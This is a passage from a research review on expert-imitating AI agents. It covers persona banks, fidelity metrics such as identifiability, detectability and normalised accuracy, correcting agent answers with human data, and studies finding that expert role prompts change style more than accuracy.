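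Others draw roles from a bank of persona descriptions. The best-known bank is probably PersonaHub, which Ge, Chan and colleagues introduced in *Scaling Synthetic Data Creation with 1,000,000,000 Personas* (2024). They showed a model web pages and asked it who would be likely to read, write, like or dislike them. A technical page might yield "a machine learning researcher focused on neural network architectures and attention mechanisms". To include people who are less visible on the web, they also asked the model who might be close to each person already described. A nurse at a children's hospital, for example, led to a description of a child. After they removed near-duplicates, about 1.016 billion descriptions remained, most of them only a sentence or two long.

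Ge and colleagues made PersonaHub to produce varied training data. In their main test, GPT-4 wrote 1.09 million mathematics problems, each prompted by a different description of a person. Problems prompted by descriptions of mathematical professionals tended to be harder, so the assigned role does affect what a model writes. But the descriptions are guesses about who might be interested in a web page, and they usually don't describe a real person.

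Later banks are much more detailed. *MatrAIx* (2026) has 8.3 billion records with up to 1,290 attributes each, some based on biographies and surveys and others generated from statistical distributions. In a controlled study of 400 trials, agents showed or suppressed the assigned behaviour correctly 91.5% of the time, so they mostly followed their descriptions, but this is useful only if the descriptions are right. *PersonaScienceBench* (2026) uses MatrAIx profiles to simulate researchers working with scientific agents and compares the results with runs without a persona.

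The usual fault of invented and banked roles is that they lack detail. *DeepPersona* (2025) describes synthetic personas as often shallow and simplistic, and proposes generating more detailed ones. But the added detail may be inaccurate. *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch* (2025) points out that real data about people are scattered across separate sources, so a builder cannot simply combine them into complete individuals. A model that fills in the missing attributes may produce a consistent character whose combination of traits is rare or absent among real specialists.

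Further training, often called fine-tuning, puts the material into the model itself, so the prompt doesn't need to include any passages. The builder continues training the base model on a person's writings, which adjusts its internal numbers to make similar text more likely. This can plausibly capture habits of style that are hard to describe in a role, but it stores a person's exact positions poorly, especially those they stated only once or twice. Kassis cites a 2024 comparison by Ovadia and colleagues in which retrieval worked better than fine-tuning for supplying facts, both new ones and ones that had appeared in the model's earlier training. The typical fault is a fluent answer in the person's style that states a position they never took, with no retrieved passage to check it against.

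## How is fidelity to a specialist measured?

Researchers use different measures of fidelity for an agent's text, its individual answers and the answers of a whole group. Most of these scores mean little unless we know how consistent the specialists themselves are.

### Whose agent wrote this?

Identifiability is how well one can tell which specialist an agent is imitating from its answers. Helm and Dassori put the same 30 questions on monetary policy to all seventeen of their Fed agents and converted each answer into an embedding. They then trained a classifier, a program that sorts items into categories, to name the agent behind each answer. An agent's score is the classifier's recall:

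recall = answers by this agent that the classifier attributes to it / all answers by this agent

Random guessing among n agents would be right 1/n of the time, or about 0.06 for seventeen agents. Suppose Anna Holm's agent and three colleagues' agents each answer ten questions, and the classifier correctly attributes seven of the Holm agent's answers. The classifier's recall for the Holm agent is then 0.7, compared with a chance rate of 0.25.

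This procedure compares the agents only with each other. The classifier is not trained on any text by the real Holm, so an agent that ended every answer with the price of bread would be perfectly identifiable even if Holm never talked about bread. Kassis instead showed each answer to a judge (another language model) and asked it to pick one of four experts' names. The judge can draw on its information about the real people, which may be a stereotype. Kassis shuffled the names and required a choice because a judge that favours the first name, or gives no answer, would distort the score.

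### Telling the agent from the person

Detectability is how well one can tell an agent's text from the specialist's own. It also uses a classifier, which this time has only two categories, real and generated:

detectability = 1 − (error rate of the best classifier / error rate of guessing)

With equal numbers of real and generated texts, guessing is wrong half the time. If the best classifier is wrong on 40% of the texts, detectability is 1 − 0.40/0.50 = 0.20. A score of 0 means the classifier does no better than guessing, and 1 means it is never wrong.

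Helm, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a digital twin of U.S. Congress*, used this measure on agents that imitate members of Congress on Twitter. They gave each agent the first 20 characters of 100 real tweets by its member and had it write the rest. They then used a classifier to try to separate the results from 100 other real tweets. They also ran the test on two sets of real tweets by the same member. Two random samples of one person's writing differ only by chance, but a classifier can pick up chance differences when the samples are small, so the score is rarely exactly zero.

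Comparing two real samples from the same specialist gives a practical floor for the agent's score. If two samples of Holm's speeches score 0.10 against each other, her agent's 0.20 is only 0.10 above the best score that could reasonably be expected. In Helm and Dassori's Fed study, the floor averaged 0.15. The floor is an estimate, and for 16 of 100 members of Congress, the agent scored at or below it.

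A low score means that one kind of classifier failed to tell the imitation from the real text. Both studies used simple classifiers based on embeddings, which mostly reflect what a text is about. A colleague who knows Holm's turns of phrase might spot the imitation at once. In the Fed study, the text treated as real consisted of statements of position written by a model, so a low score there is weak evidence that an agent writes like its member.

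### Matching answers one by one

For questions with a single answer, the usual measure is exact match, the share of questions on which the agent's answer is identical to the specialist's. An agent that gives Holm's answer to 12 questions out of 20 scores 0.60. Whether that is good depends on the questions. If Holm voted to hold at 15 of 20 meetings, an agent that always answers "hold" scores 0.75 without any knowledge of her.

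When people can tick several options, exact match is too harsh, because one stray tick counts as a complete miss. Jaccard overlap gives partial credit:

J(A, B) = options that both ticked / options that at least one ticked

Suppose a security analyst ticks staffing, false alarms and budget as their main problems, and the agent ticks staffing, false alarms and training. They share two of the four options that at least one of them ticked, so the overlap is 0.50. Hamming similarity, a related measure, also counts options that neither ticked as agreement. On a list of ten options, the same answers would score 0.80 because they differ on only two. Long lists of unpopular options therefore inflate Hamming scores.

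Giarimpampa, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts*, used all three measures to compare agents with professionals in security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's networks for attacks. For ratings from 1 to 5, they took the difference between medians. A model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so they ran every model ten times and kept the most common answer, or the median for ratings. They also compared shuffled answers to see how much agreement chance would produce. Combining ten runs makes the agent's answer more stable, but it hides how often the agent gave a different answer, which a study of spread would need to know.

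### Matching a group

Some studies have only the percentages of specialists who chose each option. The comparison is then between two distributions, P for the agents and Q for the specialists. Jensen-Shannon divergence measures how far each lies from their average, M:

JS(P, Q) = ½ Σ Pᵢ log₂(Pᵢ / Mᵢ) + ½ Σ Qᵢ log₂(Qᵢ / Mᵢ)

The sums run over the options. The result is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no option in common. Chi-square divergence squares each gap and divides it by the specialists' share:

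χ²(P, Q) = Σ (Pᵢ − Qᵢ)² / Qᵢ

It is also 0 for a perfect match but has no upper limit. Here are both measures for two invented panels of agents, set against economists who were asked what the Fed will do next:

| | Hold | Raise | Cut | Jensen-Shannon | Chi-square |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 70% | 29% | 1% | | |
| Panel A | 60% | 30% | 10% | 0.034 | 0.82 |
| Panel B | 45% | 54% | 1% | 0.047 | 0.30 |

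Panel A is closer by Jensen-Shannon, but Panel B is much closer by chi-square. Almost all of Panel A's chi-square score comes from the option to cut, where the gap is 0.09 and the calculation is 0.09² / 0.01 = 0.81. Because chi-square divides by the option's share, a modest error on a rare answer adds a lot to the score. Panel B gets the most popular answer wrong but still scores better by chi-square because its errors fall on common options.

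Giarimpampa and colleagues saw this disagreement in real data because their models put too much weight on options that few professionals chose. Chi-square is the better choice if rare views matter, such as when the rare answer is that a system is unsafe, but it needs a large human sample. One survey they simulated had 20 respondents, so each person moved an option by five percentage points. If an agent chose an option that no specialist chose, the formula divides by zero.

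Neither measure records who gave which answer, so neither would detect the mismatch in Holm's committee, where the vote split was correct but the votes came from the wrong agents.

### How consistent are the specialists?

The difference between an agent and the specialist it imitates is easier to judge when one knows how much the specialist's colleagues differ. Kahneman, Rosenfield and colleagues (2016), in *Noise*, had professionals at two financial companies put a dollar value on the same cases. For each pair of people, they divided the difference between the two valuations by their average, so $900 and $1,100 differ by 20%. Executives had expected differences of 5% to 10%. The averages were 48% at one company and 60% at the other, and people with five or more years in the job disagreed about as much as everyone else. An agent that differed from its specialist by 30% on this measure would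 be closer to the specialist than a typical colleague is.

An agent that represents a type of specialist may only need to resemble a real one as closely as a colleague would. An agent meant to be Holm must come closer than that, because another member of her committee would also meet that standard.

Agreement is easy to confuse with reliability. *When Experts Disagree* (2018), on expert surveys in political science, defines agreement as raters giving interchangeable answers and reliability as their ratings rising and falling together. If one economist rates the riskiness of three banks as 1, 2 and 3 and another rates them 3, 4 and 5, they never agree, but their ratings correlate perfectly. If a study reports only the correlation between agent and specialist, readers can't tell whether there is a constant gap like this one.

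The second benchmark is how often specialists repeat their own answers, but the evidence on this is patchy. Kahneman and colleagues cite software developers whose estimates of the time a task would take differed by 71% on average between two days, and pathologists whose two ratings of the same biopsies correlated at only 0.61. The doctors in *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest* were more consistent. They often disagreed with each other about whether a patient could have recovered, but in 34 repeat assessments the median change in a doctor's own rating was zero. *Application and Evaluation of an Expert Judgment Elicitation Procedure for Correlations* reports a reliability of 0.22 after 4.5 months, where 0.6 would count as moderate, but only three experts replied and the margin of error was very wide. Ashton (2000) reviewed research of this kind, found that consistency varied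 by field, and called knowledge of the subject "quite meager". A researcher therefore can't borrow a figure from another profession and has to put the same questions to the same specialists twice.

### Dividing by the person's own consistency

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, did this with ordinary Americans. They built 1,052 agents from two-hour interviews and compared the agents' answers with the people's on the General Social Survey, a long-running poll of attitudes. The people took the survey again two weeks later. The score is a ratio:

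normalised accuracy = how often the agent matches the person / how often the person repeats their own answer

The agents matched 68.85% of people's answers, and the people repeated 81.25% of their own answers two weeks later, so the normalised accuracy was 0.85. Dividing the two is reasonable because an agent can't be expected to predict answers that the person would change within two weeks. But it raises the score, and random guessing, which would match 27% of answers, would still score 0.33. Subtracting 27 percentage points from both figures before dividing gives about 0.77. Agents that knew only a person's age, gender, race and political ideology had a normalised accuracy of 0.71, so the interview added about 0.14.

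A score of 1 doesn't mean a perfect imitation either. A judge might grant bail 70% of the time and refuse it 30% in a certain type of borderline case, depending on her mood. Two of her decisions on the same file will agree 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time. An agent that always grants bail matches her 70% of the time, so its normalised accuracy is 0.70 / 0.58 = 1.21. It scores higher than the judge would against herself, even though it reproduces none of her variability.

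The gap between the two rounds is especially hard to choose for specialists. They may remember their answers if it is short, but over a longer gap an economist will have seen new inflation figures and may sensibly change an answer, which then counts as inconsistency in the ratio.

### Quantities nobody can observe

Specialists are often asked questions whose answers can't be checked, such as how likely attackers with a certain AI tool would be to break into a certain kind of hospital. In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) put such questions to panels of agents using the Delphi method, in which panellists give estimates, see an anonymous summary of the others' reasons, and revise. Because they couldn't check the answers, they looked for failures that would show the panels were unreliable.

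One check is calibration on similar quantities that are known. Lorenz and Fritz took published success rates of AI systems on cybersecurity tests, hid one system's rate, and had the agents estimate it from the rest. A calibration error puts similar estimates into groups and compares each group with what happened:

calibration error = Σ (share of estimates in the group) × |average estimate − actual rate|

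Suppose the agents give ten attacks a 20% chance and ten others a 70% chance, and three of the first ten and six of the second succeed. Each group is off by 10 points, so the calibration error is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.10. But agents can have a low error without distinguishing likely attacks from unlikely ones. Nine of the twenty attacks succeeded, so agents that gave every attack a 45% chance would have an error of zero. Lorenz and Fritz therefore also report the correlation between estimates and true values.

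The other check is whether estimates respond to evidence. Relevant information should move them in the right direction, and removing it should move them back towards a vague guess. Lorenz and Fritz removed the names of the AI systems and of the tests, and on two of the three tests the correlation with the truth fell from above 0.9 to below zero. The negative values arise at least partly because an agent with nothing else to go on will tend to guess the average of the systems it can see. If the true rates are 10%, 20% and 60%, and the agent sees only the other two when estimating each one, the averages are 40%, 35% and 15%, which fall as the truth rises.

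A name is evidence, but it can also help a model recall published scores it saw in training. Restoring the names would then improve the model's estimates without any reasoning about the systems. Lorenz and Fritz tested separately for memorisation, and two of the three sets of scores came out after their two leading models had finished training. A bigger worry is that success on a published test may poorly predict success against a real hospital, in which case good calibration on the first shows little about the second.

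Lorenz and Fritz treat agreement with human panels only as supporting evidence, because experts can be wrong. In a test of fidelity, however, agreement is the main result. The evidence test also needs a human comparison. If a bad inflation report moves Holm's forecast by 0.3 points and her agent's by 0.1, the agent has responded in the right direction but only a third as much as she did.

### When an agent can replace some human answers

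If a researcher with too few specialists simply adds agents' answers to the human ones, any bias in the agents' answers will carry over into the result. In *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026) use the term "statistical substitutability" for how far agents can reduce the number of human answers a study needs while keeping its conclusions about people valid.

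The method they rely on, prediction-powered inference, uses people to correct the agents. Suppose 100 economists forecast inflation of 3.0% on average, and their own agents forecast 2.6%. The agents run 0.4 points low. Agents of 1,000 other economists, whom nobody has surveyed, average 2.7%. Adding the correction gives an estimate of 3.1% for the profession. The general formula includes a weight, λ, between 0 and 1:

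estimate = λ × (average of the unsurveyed economists' agents) + average of (human answer − λ × own agent's answer)

At λ = 0 the agents drop out and only the human average is left. The correction takes care of bias. Whether 3.1% is any more precise than the plain human average of 3.0% depends on the correlation r between the economists' answers and their agents' answers, that is, on whether the agents of economists with unusually high forecasts also forecast high. With the best λ and an unlimited supply of agents, the gain is

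effective sample size / actual sample size = 1 / (1 − r²)

| Correlation r | 100 human answers are worth |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 101 |
| 0.2 | 104 |
| 0.5 | 133 |
| 0.7 | 196 |
| 0.9 | 526 |

At r = 0.2, the agents add about 4%. Because the supply of agents is limited, r² shrinks to r² / (1 + n/N), where n is the number of people surveyed and N is the number of further agents. If the two numbers are equal, the gain at r = 0.2 is only 2%. This limit matters more for specialists than for the general public, because there may be few unsurveyed specialists to build agents for. A study that has lost a tenth of its planned sample needs r above 0.32 to make up the loss, and one that has lost half needs r above 0.71.

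For experiments, Wang and colleagues subtract the average of each condition before calculating the correlation r. Otherwise, a change of wording that raises both people's and agents' answers will make the correlation high even when the agents cannot predict which individuals will answer higher than others.

They tried this on agents of 2,058 Americans, each built from answers to more than 500 questions, in 12 classic psychology experiments. The median correlation was 0.028. In an experiment on framing, the agents reproduced the average effect fairly well (0.94 standard deviations against 0.76 for people), but the correlation was 0.003. The highest correlation, 0.26, came from an experiment in which the agents' average effect was in the wrong direction. Even a correlation that high would make 100 human answers only as informative as 107. When the researchers hid a tenth of the human answers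 at the studies' actual sample sizes, the agents did not make up for the loss in any of the 500 repetitions for any experiment.

A person's background has no obvious bearing on many of these experiments, so they might have been an unfair test. Wang and colleagues therefore added a study of how American Democrats and Republicans think the other party sees them, where party membership matters directly. The best of six models, GPT-5.4, reached an average correlation of 0.22. Newer models came closer to the human averages than older ones from the same developer, but they weren't always better at predicting individuals. Longer descriptions of each person helped some models and hurt others. Human answers were good at correcting the agents' average error, a separate benefit from making the estimate more precise.

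None of the people in these studies were answering as specialists. Someone with a long public record may be more predictable on the subjects it covers, so a builder would have to measure the correlation, r, for the particular specialists and question. Wang and colleagues still consider weakly correlated agents useful for testing questionnaires and suggesting hypotheses, where a person will check the result.

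### What to compare the agent with

A grounded agent's score is hard to interpret alone, because most of it may come from the base model rather than the retrieved knowledge. Kassis also ran the same base model in several other set-ups, which together make a good minimum set of comparisons for any test.

| Comparison | What the model gets | What a better score than this shows |
|---|---|---|
| No role | The question | The set-up as a whole adds something |
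| One-line role | The specialist's name or job | The added material matters, beyond the label |
| From-memory profile | A profile that the same model wrote from its training | The sources supply something the model didn't already have |
| Plain search over the same texts | Passages found by keyword | Compiling a profile beats looking things up |

The from-memory profile is the easiest comparison to leave out, and probably the most informative for famous people, because a model's training data already includes a lot about them. Helm and colleagues compared a generic assistant, a one-line role, and a role with a retrieved tweet. This measures what the tweet adds to the name, but not what a profile from memory would have added. Kassis also suggests giving a compiled profile and a search the same amount of text, because a longer prompt may have an advantage.

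Even with good comparisons, a test can't show much benefit from an expert profile if the base model already does well on it. If the base model gets 96% of the questions right, the profile can add at most four percentage points. Both of Kassis's tests of judgement hit this kind of ceiling. Kassis proposes choosing decisions on which the specialist's documented view differs from the model's default answer.

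In *Know Thyself*, Bhat, Shukla and Karande (2025) tested whether agents with invented personas knew about air travel, gym equipment and video games, with questions such as why one should bring a towel to the gym. The best and worst set-ups scored similarly, and they concluded that the agents had enough background knowledge. But questions this easy can't distinguish knowledge of a field from common sense. Other problems are that two of the models that answered the questions had also helped write them, and that GPT-4 marked the answers, though human raters did too.

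A subtler fault is writing the test questions from the agent's own sources. Kassis drew 20 questions about obscure positions from the same texts used to build the profiles, and acknowledges that the profiles scored perfectly because of that design. The questions were a fair test only of the set-ups whose material hadn't supplied the answers.

Training data can also reveal the answers. A model trained on text about the Fed's 2022 decisions may appear to predict them, so the safest test uses decisions made after its training ended. Retrieved documents can reveal answers too. When Helm and Dassori dated meeting transcripts by the meeting instead of by their later release, prediction accuracy rose from 0.69 to 0.75.

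When there is no answer key, many studies have another model judge which answer sounds more like the specialist. Kassis's four judges gave different verdicts on the same pairs of answers, so relying on a single judge is risky. Kassis recommends using judges from several developers and accepts a finding only if all of them support it. Judges that agree can still share a stereotype, so people who know the specialist's work would be a better check.

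Repeated runs can make a study look larger than it is. Giarimpampa and colleagues ran six personas ten times each on every model, which gave 60 simulated responses per model, but they had only six real professionals to compare them with. More runs would show more precisely how each model tends to answer, but the study would need more professionals to show whether those six were typical.

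## Does telling a model that it is an expert change what it can do?

The role description is the easiest part of an expert agent to write. It is also the easiest to test alone, because a researcher can ask the same model the same question with and without it. AI companies have encouraged the use of role descriptions. Basil, Shapiro and colleagues (2025), in *Playing Pretend*, cite Google's advice to "assign a role" and a template from Anthropic that reads "You are an expert AI tax analyst". Most tests find that a role changes how an answer reads, but they provide much less evidence that it makes the answer more likely to be right.

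### The early claims

An influential early claim came from *ExpertPrompting* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2023). For each request, GPT-3.5 wrote a paragraph about the ideal person to answer it, such as a physicist specialising in atomic structure for a question about atoms, then answered with that paragraph in its prompt. GPT-4 compared 500 of these answers with ordinary ones and preferred the expert version 48.5% of the time and the ordinary version 23%. The researchers shuffled the order of the answers and deleted giveaway openings such as "As a physicist", but they did not check them against an answer key. The expert answers were also longer, averaging 138 words against 108, and AI judges often favour longer answers.

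Vaugrante, Niepert and Hagendorff (2024), in *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?*, tested the method against an answer key, using 750 reasoning questions that they had checked by hand for errors. Across six models, accuracy rose by about 1%, which could easily be chance (p = 0.21). They call this a failure to replicate, but the original study measured a judge's preference rather than accuracy, so both results can be true.

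Zheng, Pei and colleagues (2023), in *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*, tested 162 roles on 2,410 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering school, college and professional subjects. Adding a role did not improve accuracy overall in the four families of open models they tried. Roles that fitted the question, such as a lawyer for a legal question, gave accuracy only 0.4 percentage points higher than roles that didn't.

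Accuracy rose a lot when Zheng and colleagues picked the best of the 162 roles for each question after seeing the results, but luck could produce much of that gain. If a model gets a hard question right 30% of the time whatever its role, the chance that it gets the question right in at least one of ten roles is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or 97%. Most of the researchers' methods for choosing a role in advance barely beat picking one at random.

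Roles have some effect beyond models' usual sensitivity to wording. *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?* (Luz de Araujo and Roth, 2024) compared 162 personas with 30 paraphrases of "a helpful assistant". In all seven models tested, answers varied more between personas than between paraphrases.

### Matched and mismatched experts

Basil and colleagues tested six models from OpenAI and Google, including GPT-4o, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on harder questions. They used 198 PhD-level science questions from GPQA Diamond and 300 questions on engineering, law and chemistry from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question. Each model answered each question 25 times under each prompt. Some prompts told the model it was a world-class expert, either in the question's field or in another one. Others told it that it was a layperson, a young child, or a toddler who thinks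 the moon is made of cheese.

On GPQA Diamond, no expert role reliably improved any model, even when the role's field matched the question's. On MMLU-Pro, no expert role significantly improved five of the six models, and there were nine significant drops. Five expert roles modestly raised the accuracy of the sixth model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, including the engineering expert, which raised it by 8.9 percentage points. Gemini 2.5 Flash showed no such gain, so Basil and colleagues suspect the gains are specific to Gemini 2.0 Flash.

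Ignorant roles had clearer effects. All three lowered o4-mini's accuracy on GPQA Diamond, and the toddler role lowered GPT-4o's. But the young child role raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy by 9.8 points. With so many combinations of model, role and exam, a few results like that are likely by chance. The baseline instructions already called the model "a very intelligent assistant", so the comparison may slightly understate any benefit from the expert roles.

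When Gemini 2.5 Flash was told it was an expert in an unrelated field, it declined to answer in an average of 10.56 of 25 attempts per question, usually citing a lack of expertise.

Kang, Yu and Kim (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Occupational Personas on Domain-Specific QA*, saw the same behaviour in older models. They gave occupations to GPT-3.5 and other models and asked college-level science questions from MMLU. These are GPT-3.5's scores:

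| Role | Biology | Chemistry | Physics |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.6% | 47.7% | 54.3% |
| Scientist | 74.2% | 51.6% | 52.2% |
| Biologist | 74.3% | 47.0% | 40.2% |
| Chemist | 72.1% | 49.9% | 42.5% |
| Physicist | 71.8% | 51.4% | 50.5% |
| Artist | 58.6% | 37.8% | 28.2% |

When told it was a chemist, the model gained 2.2 points in chemistry, or about two questions out of 100, but it scored even higher in chemistry when told it was a physicist. The physicist role also lowered its physics score compared with having no role. These results give little evidence that assigning a role activates expertise.

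The model's scores fell sharply when it was told to be an artist, mostly because it refused to answer questions. In physics it declined 40% of the questions and got about 47% of the rest right, not far below its score with no role. One of the prompts that Kang and colleagues used told the model to "closely mirror the knowledge and abilities of this persona", so it was arguably following instructions when it refused. The smaller Llama-3-8B rarely refused, and its physics score as an artist fell only from 48.4% to 44.1%.

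### What a role ought to do

In *Principled Personas*, Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) proposed three criteria based on what a user would want a role to do. They applied the criteria to nine open models on 27 tasks totaling 21,575 questions.

One criterion is that a matching expert role should at least do no harm:

expertise advantage = accuracy with the expert role − accuracy with no role

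Another is robustness, meaning that irrelevant details should change nothing. The researchers told the models that they had one of twelve names or one of six favourite colours, calculated the same difference for each, and used the worst as the score. The ideal score is zero.

They call the remaining criterion fidelity, but it concerns accuracy and not likeness to any person. It asks whether accuracy rises in the order one would expect, for instance from an uneducated person to a graduate. The score is Kendall's τ, a measure of how well two rankings agree:

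τ = (pairs of roles in the expected order − pairs in the wrong order) / all pairs

If an uneducated role scores 60%, a high-school role 66% and a graduate role 64%, two of the three pairs are in the expected order, so τ = (2 − 1) / 3 = 0.33.

Expert roles usually had no measurable effect. Depending on the model and the kind of role, they helped or made no significant difference in 78% to 100% of tasks. The best result came from Llama-3.1-70B with moderately specialised roles, which improved performance on 37% of tasks and harmed it on none. But another model had written those roles separately for each question, and the most specialised ones were as specific as an expert in "properties of the ceiling function". A role that specific reveals the question's topic, so it may work as a hint. Hand-written roles such as "an expert in math" produced no significant average gain.

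The models did badly on robustness. A name or favourite colour significantly lowered accuracy in 14% to 59% of tasks, depending on the model, and the worst drop was almost 30 points. Keeping only the worst of twelve names exaggerates the problem, because chance alone will make the worst effect negative. Still, the estimated average effect of names and colours was also a significant drop in accuracy. Telling the models to ignore irrelevant details helped the largest ones but made the smaller ones worse. These results are a reason to worry about giving agents long biographies, but each role contained only one detail, so the study didn't test the effect of a whole biography.

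Each step up in education added 0.7 points on average, each step in specialisation 0.8, and each step towards the right field 0.2. The largest Llama and Gemma models often followed the education ranking, while the Qwen models mostly didn't.

### Better marks for writing

Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, tested roles on exam questions and open requests. MMLU accuracy was 71.6% with no role, 68.0% with the shortest expert description and 66.3% with the longest. They suggest that a role shifts the model's attention from recalling facts to following instructions. The larger drop with the longest description is consistent with this explanation, but the researchers did not test it directly.

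Results were different for open requests. On MT-Bench, where an AI judge marks answers out of ten, expert roles raised scores in five of eight categories, including writing, role-play and extracting information from a text (up 0.65). Scores fell by 0.65 in coding, 0.20 in humanities and 0.10 in mathematics. Each category has only ten questions, so these figures are rough.

Two of their examples show what the judge was rewarding. A plain email asking a supervisor for feedback on a report scored 7, while the expert version, which added a subject line and three numbered points to comment on, scored 9. The other question was how likely two dice are to total at least 3. The plain model correctly answered 35/36, but in the role of a mathematician it miscounted the outcomes and got the answer wrong.

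Hu and colleagues also tested models trained on a stronger model's written reasoning. These models improved at reasoning, coding and science when given any role, even one that didn't fit the task. The extra text in the prompt seems to have mattered more than the expertise it described. To address these mixed effects, they developed PRISM, a method that trains a model to use expert behaviour only on requests where it helps.

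Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, looked more closely at the writing. GPT-4o mini answered 1,140 open questions in six fields, such as whether chest pain on the stairs is worrying or how interest rates bring down inflation. It was given no role, a general expert role, or a role chosen from a collection of 38. A search picked this last role by similarity of meaning, and in one version a second model then chose from the search's shortlist. The study retrieved only role descriptions, never material such as medical guidelines or economics papers, so the results don't show whether source material helps.

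Claude Haiku 4.5 marked the answers out of five without knowing which prompt had produced them:

| Role | Accuracy | Expert depth | Clarity | Average of six marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.05 | 3.64 | 4.90 | 4.39 |
| General expert | 4.05 | 3.82 | 4.72 | 4.37 |
| Chosen by search | 3.99 | 3.90 | 4.51 | 4.35 |
| Chosen by search and a second model | 4.01 | 3.92 | 4.55 | 4.38 |

Answers with a role were deeper but harder to read, a tradeoff the average scores don't show. Those with a retrieved role were also considerably longer. On requests for advice, the best-chosen roles scored slightly higher than no role (4.40 against 4.38), perhaps because caution and structure are useful there. On requests for an explanation, they scored lower (4.32 against 4.44). These differences are small and come from one model's answers and one AI judge.

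In *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (November 2026) tested newer models. They took real conversations in which users had assigned a role and rewrote each request in two versions that differed only in the role. Both versions included the same checkable instructions, such as a limit of eight sentences. Scores for expert depth rose by nearly 20 percentage points in the Qwen3.5 models and by 8 in GPT-5.4, but did not rise in Claude Sonnet 4.6. In one case, adding "as a data scientist" to a request about predicting sepsis in patients with brain and spinal injuries changed a generic answer into one that warned against giving some of these patients too much fluid.

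But in all eight models, the share of answers that followed every checkable instruction fell by 17 to 30 points. A program checked compliance, so the result did not depend on a judge's taste, and longer answers did not explain the drop.

Assigning a role also tended to increase the number of specific but unsupported claims. Ji and colleagues classified 321 such claims from the largest Qwen model by hand, and about a third were statistics. The average increase was small, though, and it disappeared once they controlled for answer length, since longer answers have more room for made-up claims.

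### Role and source material, varied separately

None of these experiments gave the model anything to read about the field. Resendez, Hornback and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Aware LLMs for Healthcare Requirements Engineering*, varied the assigned role and the reading material independently, so theirs is the most direct comparison of the two. The task was to list the requirements (what the system must do and how well) for a secure system to share health and genetic data across Europe.

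The researchers had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro generate lists of requirements with no role, as a paediatrician or as a geneticist. In each case, they supplied no material, a summary of the project proposal, or literature on the subject. They ran each of the 27 combinations 50 times, producing 1,350 lists. They compared these with 366 requirements that people had assembled over 18 months from a literature review, surveys, workshops and focus groups with about 60 participants. A generated requirement counted as a match if its cosine similarity to any human one was at least 0.70.

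| Model | Lowest share matched | Highest share matched | Set-up with the highest share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.58% | 2.32% | Literature, no role |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.83% | 2.74% | Literature, paediatrician |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.37% | 5.33% | No material, geneticist |

The models wrote about 3.4 times as many requirements with nothing to read as they did with the literature. But the shorter lists were not reliably closer to the human list, and the role made no significant difference overall. Without material, Gemini's lists averaged about 22 items, so even its best result amounts to roughly one match per list.

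These results don't show that source material is useless, because almost nothing matched in any set-up, and a measure near zero can't detect much improvement. Nobody measured how often two groups of human experts would match each other at the same threshold, and that rate might also be low. The score also ignores coverage, so a list of two requirements with one match would get 50% while missing nearly everything on the human list.

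Other features of the design also make the comparison harder to interpret. Resendez and colleagues wrote their role descriptions from real experts' biographies and publications, so the roles already contained some background material. They put the literature at the start of the prompt as a block instead of retrieving the most relevant passages. They also accessed the models through a platform that may have added its own instructions. The human list came out of long negotiation between many kinds of people, so a paediatrician working alone would probably not reproduce it either.

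### Why the results conflict

*A Large-Scale Evaluation of Role-Enhanced Zero-Shot Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Khan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports large gains in accuracy from telling models to reason step by step as an expert. The study tested 20 mostly small or older models on seven exams, and the expert prompt beat both ordinary prompts used for comparison in about two-thirds of cases. The largest gain was on a set of algebra problems, where Gemma3-12b went from 23% to 67%.

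The most likely explanation for that figure is that the scoring program misread the model's algebra answers, and that the new prompt changed their format. Guessing would score 20% on these five-option problems, and the same model solved about 85% of another set of maths problems with the same ordinary prompt. Khan and colleagues also reported only the best role and wording for each model and exam, which favours roles for the same reason that picking the best of 162 does. They ran no significance tests. On a set of commonsense questions, Gemma3-12b fell from 85% with a plain prompt to 51%. On the algebra problems, GPT-4o-mini scored slightly higher as a politician than in its best expert role.

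Most of the remaining disagreement comes from the tasks. Roles tend to add structure, caution and technical vocabulary, which earn no credit on a multiple-choice exam. Forecasting is similar, since removing the economists' descriptions from Iadisernia and Camassa's euro-area forecasts made no measurable difference to accuracy. Results also vary by model, as the two Gemini Flash models and the two answers to "you are an artist" show. When there is no answer key, results also depend on the judge. Ji and colleagues had other AI judges re-mark 200 pairs of answers, and the judges all agreed that roles added depth but disagreed about whether roles made the answers more or less correct.

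A more serious problem for anyone building an expert agent is that the accuracy tests don't compare the model's answers with a specialist's. People with PhDs score about 65% on GPQA Diamond questions in their own field, so a model that scores 85% in the role of a physicist is too accurate to be a good imitation. Even a score of 65% would be weak evidence of a good imitation, because two people who each score 65% could both be right on as few as 30% of the questions.

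Some of the failures in these tests might be good imitations. An economist may well decline a physics question, as Gemini 2.5 Flash did, and a convincing toddler should fail a PhD-level exam. The young-child role that gained 9.8 points improved the exam result but was an absurd imitation of a child. The marks for expert depth have a similar weakness, because the judges had no answers from real cardiologists or economists for comparison. Testing likeness would require recording which questions physicists get wrong and which wrong answers they choose, then checking whether the role makes the model choose the same ones.

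## How closely does an agent resemble the named specialist whose words it retrieves?

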